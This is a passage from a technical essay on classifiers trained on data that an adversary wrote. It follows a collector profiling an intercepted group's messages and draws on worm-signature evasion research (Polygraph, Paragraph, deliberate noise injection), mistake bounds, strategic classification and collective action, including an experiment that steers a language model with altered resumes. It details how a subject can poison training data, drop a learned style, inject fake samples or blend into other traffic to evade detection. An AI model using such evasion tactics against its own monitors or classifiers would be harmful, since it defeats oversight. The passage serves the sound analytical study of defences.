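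The tenth group's messages could pass all of these checks. They come from the group, nobody has altered them since, and the collector can document every step from the interception to the training run. The group is also probably the most authoritative source on how it writes. The checks are designed to catch someone who tampers with data after its author has finished, so they can miss an adversary who is the author.

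The NSA guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how, but notes that they can't show by themselves whether the content is true. It also tells organizations to check, as far as they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate before they take it in. That advice covers data from a source that is authentic but hostile. Signatures and checksums can't perform this check, however, because they don't show what a message leaves out or whether its author meant it.

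NIST comes closer to describing the collector's problem, since its taxonomy includes clean-label poisoning. But its advice on cleaning training data against attacks that damage a model's overall performance still relies on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones that adversaries don't control. It also suggests that organizations can protect a dataset's provenance and integrity once they have cleaned it. When the subject has written every sample in a class, there are no regular samples to compare against, so this protection would preserve the subject's version of itself.

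Good records are still worth keeping because they make other information usable later. If the collector learns that the leadership knew about the interception, it can use a record of which account sent each message to remove only the leadership's messages. If it learns when the group found out, it can use a reliable log of arrival times to separate the older messages from the newer ones.

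## What the subject must keep doing

Even without trusted samples, older records or independent sources, the collector can prove that its classifier's error rate on the subject's later messages is at most the error rate on the collected messages plus the distance between the two kinds of message. The subject sets that distance, but making it large can interfere with the purpose of the subject's messages.

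### From collected messages to later ones

The distance here is total variation distance, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the collected and later messages. One such event is that the classifier gets a message wrong, so

error on later messages ≤ error on collected messages + total variation distance.

Suppose the tenth group writes everything in an artificial style while the collector is gathering data, and the classifier fails to recognize 3% of these messages. If the group later drops the style in 40% of its messages, the distance is at most 0.4, so the classifier may fail to recognize up to 43% of the later messages.

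The miss rate would reach 43% only if the classifier missed every message without the style and the group dropped the style only in messages that the classifier would otherwise have recognized. If the group drops it at random, the worst case is 0.6 × 3% + 40%, or 41.8%. The classifier might still recognize messages without the style, but the collected data doesn't guarantee this.

The bound requires a fixed labeling rule, meaning that the same message always has the same correct label. This holds for errors on the tenth group's own messages, because their correct label is always "tenth group". It can fail for the other nine groups if, for example, the ninth group picks up a phrase that only the tenth used to write. Identical messages may then come from a different sender, and the collector has to add to the bound the share of messages whose correct label has changed.

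*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of models that change the behavior they predict, gives a related bound that uses another measure of distance. A new model's error is at most its error on data gathered under an earlier model, plus a term that grows with the difference between the models and with how strongly people react to such differences. A lender could calculate that term in advance if it knew how strongly borrowers react to its credit scores, but the collector can't, because a group waiting to drop its style may do so without any change in the model.

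### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually estimate a classifier's error rate by testing it on data held out from training. The collector might train on 5,400 of the tenth group's messages and test on the other 600. If the classifier gets 18 of those 600 wrong, its estimated error rate is 3%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. With 6,000 test messages, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points.

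But the group wrote the test messages too, in the same style as the training messages. The test therefore estimates the first term of the bound but gives no information about the second. The group could supply the same 6,000 messages, and the classifier would get the same score, whether the group kept its style forever or dropped it the next day.

The collector can keep watching the account after training. If the group drops its style there, the collector gets correctly labeled messages in the group's ordinary writing. A few of these may be enough to repair the classifier, as a few unaltered pictures were in the image experiments. To prevent this, the group has to keep using the style on the watched account for as long as the collector keeps training, and do its real business elsewhere.

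### What a worm cannot change

Computer worms are a well-studied case in which the adversary writes every genuine sample of a class. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by exploiting a flaw in their software. To stop it, a network filter searches incoming traffic for a signature, a pattern that the worm's traffic contains and ordinary traffic doesn't. Some systems learn signatures by comparing samples of both kinds of traffic.

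A worm can disguise most of its content by encrypting it differently in every copy. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song presented a system that relied on the parts a worm can't disguise. They surveyed more than fifteen software flaws and found that for nearly all of them, any successful attack had to contain certain fixed strings of bytes. Some of these strings are keywords that lead the server to the faulty code. Others are parts of a memory address, and sometimes only a few addresses will work. For the CodeRed worm, only six would work across two releases of Windows 2000.

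A single string of this kind is often short enough to appear in ordinary traffic too, so Polygraph combined several. One type of signature requires all the strings, a second requires them in a particular order, and a third adds up a score for each string.

A filter that looks only for strings the worm needs to work catches every working copy. The worm's author can change everything else, bringing the total variation distance between early and late copies close to 1, without raising the filter's error rate. The error rate stays the same because the distance between early and late copies is zero when measured only on the features the filter uses.

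For this guarantee to hold, the defender needs outside information about what any such worm has to do, but not an honest sample of the worm's behavior. The flawed software, which the worm's author didn't write, determines what the worm has to do.

### Learning the wrong features

Polygraph had to work out from the samples which strings the attack needed. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that an attacker could mislead it even when every sample had the correct label. The early copies of the worm contain strings that the attack doesn't need. Because these strings appear in all the samples, Polygraph adds them to the signature, and later copies evade the signature by leaving them out.

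To estimate the damage, the researchers modeled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers. Their assumptions favored the defender, who recognized every worm sample that reached any of 1,000 monitored addresses and instantly sent everyone an updated signature. Without the incidental strings, five samples were enough for a correct signature, and the worm infected 4,990 computers, or 0.5%. When the attacker dropped the strings one at a time, the worm infected 330,000. A simpler version, in which the strings varied at random from copy to copy, infected 305,000.

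Hamsa, a later system, missed 5% of worms in one test of the random version after collecting 100 samples, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Hamsa stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms, so it picks up fewer incidental strings. Hamsa's designers also proved limits on how many worms it could miss, but Newsome and colleagues point out that these limits apply only to worms already in the training pool and not necessarily to later copies, a weakness that held-out tests share.

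Polygraph's score-based signatures resisted both versions of the attack. Incidental strings raised the scores of the worms that contained them, but the system set its cutoff from ordinary traffic, so the cutoff did not change and worms without the strings still scored above it.

A different attack did work against the score-based signatures. The worm copied features from an uncommon kind of legitimate message, so that those messages scored higher than the worm. The defender then had to block the legitimate messages or let every worm through, and collecting more worms didn't help. Similarly, the tenth group could fill its messages with the jargon of the ninth group's accountants. The collector would then have to either accept false alarms about the accountants or miss the tenth group.

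As a remedy, Newsome and colleagues recommend watching a vulnerable server while a worm takes it over, to see which parts of the worm's traffic cause the break-in. Incidental strings have no effect on the server, so this analysis excludes them. A similar analysis of messages would identify what a recipient needs in order to act. A supplier has to learn where to send a container, but the group could give a street address, use a nickname or write "same place as last time". Unlike a worm, which has to use whatever the flawed software accepts, people can agree on new expressions.

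### Samples that exist only to be collected

A worm can also send traffic that attacks nothing. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, studies worms that send fake attacks alongside each real one. The fakes share incidental features with the real worm but lack the strings the attack needs to work. Many collection systems store whatever arrives from a suspicious computer, so they label the fakes as worms too.

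Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a training pool in which 80% of the samples were ordinary noise rather than worms, but deliberate fakes could defeat it if they made up 50% of the pool. In one set of simulations, all three types of signature failed together in 44% of runs with one fake per worm and 62% with two. In another set, with different fakes, the figures were 20% and 85%.

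A defender who can test whether a sample breaks into a server can discard the fakes. The collector also labels by source but has no equivalent test, because a message that the tenth group wrote only for the collector to see is still a message from the tenth group. Such a message takes time to write but doesn't have to serve any other purpose. The group can discuss football in an artificial style on the watched account and order its shipments by another route.

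The need to communicate constrains only the messages actually used to communicate, and the collector may have none of these. Every genuine sample of a worm, by contrast, must carry out the same break-in as later copies.

### How many mistakes an adversary can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that any system that learns signatures from such patterns faces a problem similar to Polygraph's, whatever algorithm it uses.

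In their model, a worm must contain n necessary strings. For each one, the adversary creates a set of r strings, including the real one, that the learner can't tell apart. The learner sees one sample at a time, predicts whether it is a worm, hears the correct answer, and updates its signature. The table gives the number of mistakes that an adversary can force, with an example of ten necessary strings and 64 candidates for each:

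| Requirement on the learner | Mistakes the adversary can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make as few mistakes of any kind as possible | n log₂ r | 60 |
| The same, but the learner may choose at random | Half of n log₂ r, on average | 30 |
| Never raise a false alarm | n(r − 1) missed worms | 630 |
| Never miss a worm | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | About 10¹⁸ |

The 60 mistakes come from ten necessary strings with 64 candidates each. For one string, the adversary sends a sample that contains 32 of its candidates, along with every candidate for the other nine strings. If the learner answers "worm", the real string may be among the 32 that are missing. If it answers "not a worm", the real string may be among the 32 that are present. Either answer can be wrong, and the mistake leaves 32 candidates. Five more mistakes reduce these to one, for a total of six mistakes per string and 60 for all ten.

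A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to require every candidate until it has proof that a worm can work without it. The adversary can then drop the 63 false candidates for each string one at a time, as in the attack on Polygraph. A learner that must never miss a worm instead has to flag any sample that matches one of the 64¹⁰ possible signatures, and the adversary can send harmless samples that rule out those signatures one by one.

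The first bound is close to the best achievable. Venkataraman and colleagues note that Winnow, an existing algorithm, makes at most about n(log₂ r + log₂ n) mistakes, or roughly 93 in the example, ignoring constant factors.

In the model, the adversary knows which algorithm and features the learner uses. The other assumptions favor the learner. It can use any kind of rule, always receives correct labels, and updates after every sample. The necessary strings also never change, so what the learner finds out from each mistake stays true, and it eventually finds the right signature.

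The collector lacks the last two advantages, feedback and a fixed truth. When it wrongly attributes a message from an unknown account, usually nobody corrects it. The tenth group can also replace its habits once the collector has learned them. The number of mistakes may therefore have no limit.

The bounds weaken when worms and ordinary traffic have little in common. Suppose the learner only has to be right about worms and about traffic that regularly occurs, and let d be the largest fraction of the necessary strings that appear together in ordinary traffic. For learners that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, the number of mistakes that the adversary can certainly force falls to

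log r / log(1/d).

In the example, the lower bound is 6 if five of the ten strings appear together in ordinary traffic and about 39 if nine do. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that learning signatures may work for worms with little overlap, provided that few of the labels are wrong. A smaller lower bound allows a learner to do well but doesn't guarantee that any will. By analogy, the collector should have an easier time with a group whose business requires words that nobody else uses than with one that shares a trade and a dialect with its neighbors.

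### Charging for a disguise

A subject that can disguise itself may still decide that it isn't worth the effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other changes their input to get a better result, but only if the result is worth the effort of the change.

One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict a child's success. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 50 more to get a child admitted. The school can set the requirement at 150. Families with at least 100 books buy enough to reach it, and the others give up. The school admits the right children, although some families have to buy books they didn't want.

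The main theorem covers what the paper calls separable costs, which have the form

cost of changing x into y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

In the school example, both functions are the price of the books in a home. With enough labeled samples, the algorithm produces a classifier such that, with high probability,

accuracy after manipulation ≥ best achievable accuracy − ε.

The "best achievable accuracy" already takes manipulation into account, so it may be low if disguises are easy. For one classification task, the theorem guarantees that about 400,000 samples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, with 95% confidence. That number is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer may do in practice. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers manipulated little and the researchers' estimate of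 how hard manipulation was for them was inaccurate.

The reasoning applies to the collector's situation more readily than the theorem does. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. The spammer can remove the link to get past a filter, but the message then loses its purpose. If the collector knows what the tenth group's messages have to accomplish, it can base its detector on features that the group couldn't remove without badly undermining that purpose.

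But the theorem assumes that the training samples predate any manipulation. The tenth group manipulates the training samples, so the collector would first need trusted samples. The collector would also need to know the group's costs.

Those costs may not be separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under separable costs, changing between any two inputs must be free in at least one direction. That is plausible for books, which a family can give away, but a group may find a style hard both to adopt and to abandon. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. This holds even when the designer knows the correct label of every possible input.

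Later methods work with more realistic manipulation costs, at least in experiments. In a spam test in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), an ordinary model was 81% accurate when nobody manipulated their data and about 54% accurate when people did (guessing would give 50%). A model that correctly anticipated the manipulation was about 80% accurate over most of the range of costs tested. Knowing the costs raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, but nobody had manipulated the training data in this experiment.

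### How influence grows with the share controlled

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who coordinate changes to their own data to influence the model a company trains on it, such as freelancers who want a job platform to rate them more highly. Participants add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting mark, and try to make the model associate that signal with a label of their choice.

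Let a be the collective's overall share of the data and u the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. For an ideal learner, *Performative Prediction* states the main theorem as

success rate ≥ 1 − u(1 − a)/a.

Success means the model gives the chosen label to a random person's data once the signal has been added. If one in 1,000 ordinary samples contains the signal, the guaranteed chance of success is almost zero for a collective with 0.1% of the data, but 90.1% for one with 1% and 99.1% for one with 10%.

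The formula again requires the collective to have a majority, but only among the samples that contain the signal, because an ideal learner predicts the most common label for each input. If the signal is rare enough, a tiny share of the whole dataset is sufficient. An honest majority in the rest of the dataset, or even in the rest of the class, doesn't prevent this.

In the theorem, members can change their labels, which a subject can't do. Hardt and colleagues also analyze a version in which only people who already have the desired label add the signal, which is the tenth group's position. They tested both versions on almost 30,000 resumes, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten technical skills. Near-perfect success took fewer than 100 altered resumes when members could change the labels, and a few hundred when they could change only the text.

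The collective also has to compete with the strongest other signal in the data. In experiments, replacing some of the labels with random ones weakened the other signals and let smaller collectives succeed.

The tenth group can easily teach the classifier that one odd phrase means "tenth group". But if the group's ordinary slang and spelling remain in the same messages, the classifier may learn those competing signals as well and still recognize the group after it drops the phrase. To hide, the group must suppress every habit that would give it away, in every message the collector sees.

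Later research has made these estimates more practical. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives a minimum success rate that a collective can calculate from its own data before and after the changes. A subject would find this harder than a collective of ordinary users, because its messages reveal little about how often the other groups use a phrase. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several collectives that act on the same classifier. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends this to limited samples and includes terms for how much the collectives obstruct each other. If two of the collector's ten groups adopted the same phrase, for example, each would weaken the other's signal.

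### Learning only the other groups

The nine-way classifier described earlier is trained without the tenth group's messages, but it can only assign each message to one of its nine groups. The collector can instead use the same nine groups to train a detector that can label a message "none of these", and flag any message that gets this label.

The detector's false alarm rate is guaranteed only if the nine groups keep writing as before. Suppose the collector holds back 5,400 of their messages, scores each by how poorly it fits all nine groups, and sets the cutoff so that 54 messages, or 1%, exceed it. The detector will then flag about 1% of the nine groups' later messages, no matter what or how much the tenth group writes. This held-out test is sound because the tenth group wrote none of the messages in it.

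That independence needs checking, because the tenth group could write to members of the ninth and get them to quote its phrases in their replies. Newsome and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which the attacker plants features in ordinary traffic before having a worm to release, so that even an old recording of that traffic is unsafe.

The detector provides no guarantee of catching the tenth group. Applying the bound from the start of this section to the event "the detector flags this message" gives

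share of the tenth group's messages flagged ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance,

where the distance is now between the tenth group's messages and the combined traffic of the other nine. If the tenth group keeps this distance to 0.2, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% will flag at most 21% of its messages. The limit applies to every detector with that false alarm rate, including one trained on perfectly honest samples of the tenth group.

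Perdisci and colleagues mention earlier work on worms that use the same defense, blending into normal traffic to evade PAYL, a detector that looks for unusual byte frequencies. Blending in is easy for the tenth group if the ninth group also ships containers, but hard if nobody else does. The tenth group must also keep blending in in the messages it uses for real work, because the artificial ones did not affect the detector's training.

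Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the group's messages, but it can also cause far more false alarms. In Venkataraman and colleagues' model, a learner that must never miss a worm has to learn from harmless samples alone, and the adversary could then force about 10¹⁸ false alarms. They compare this to learning what a flower is by looking only at things that aren't flowers.

A flag also doesn't identify the sender. Suppose 100,000 new messages arrive: 94,000 from the nine groups, 1,000 from the tenth and 5,000 from people unknown to the collector. The detector flags about 940 messages from the nine groups. If it also flags every message from the tenth group and the unknown senders, only 1,000 of the 6,940 flagged messages, or 14%, come from the tenth group. To pick those out, the collector needs to know something about how the group writes, and its only examples are the messages it chose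 to ignore.
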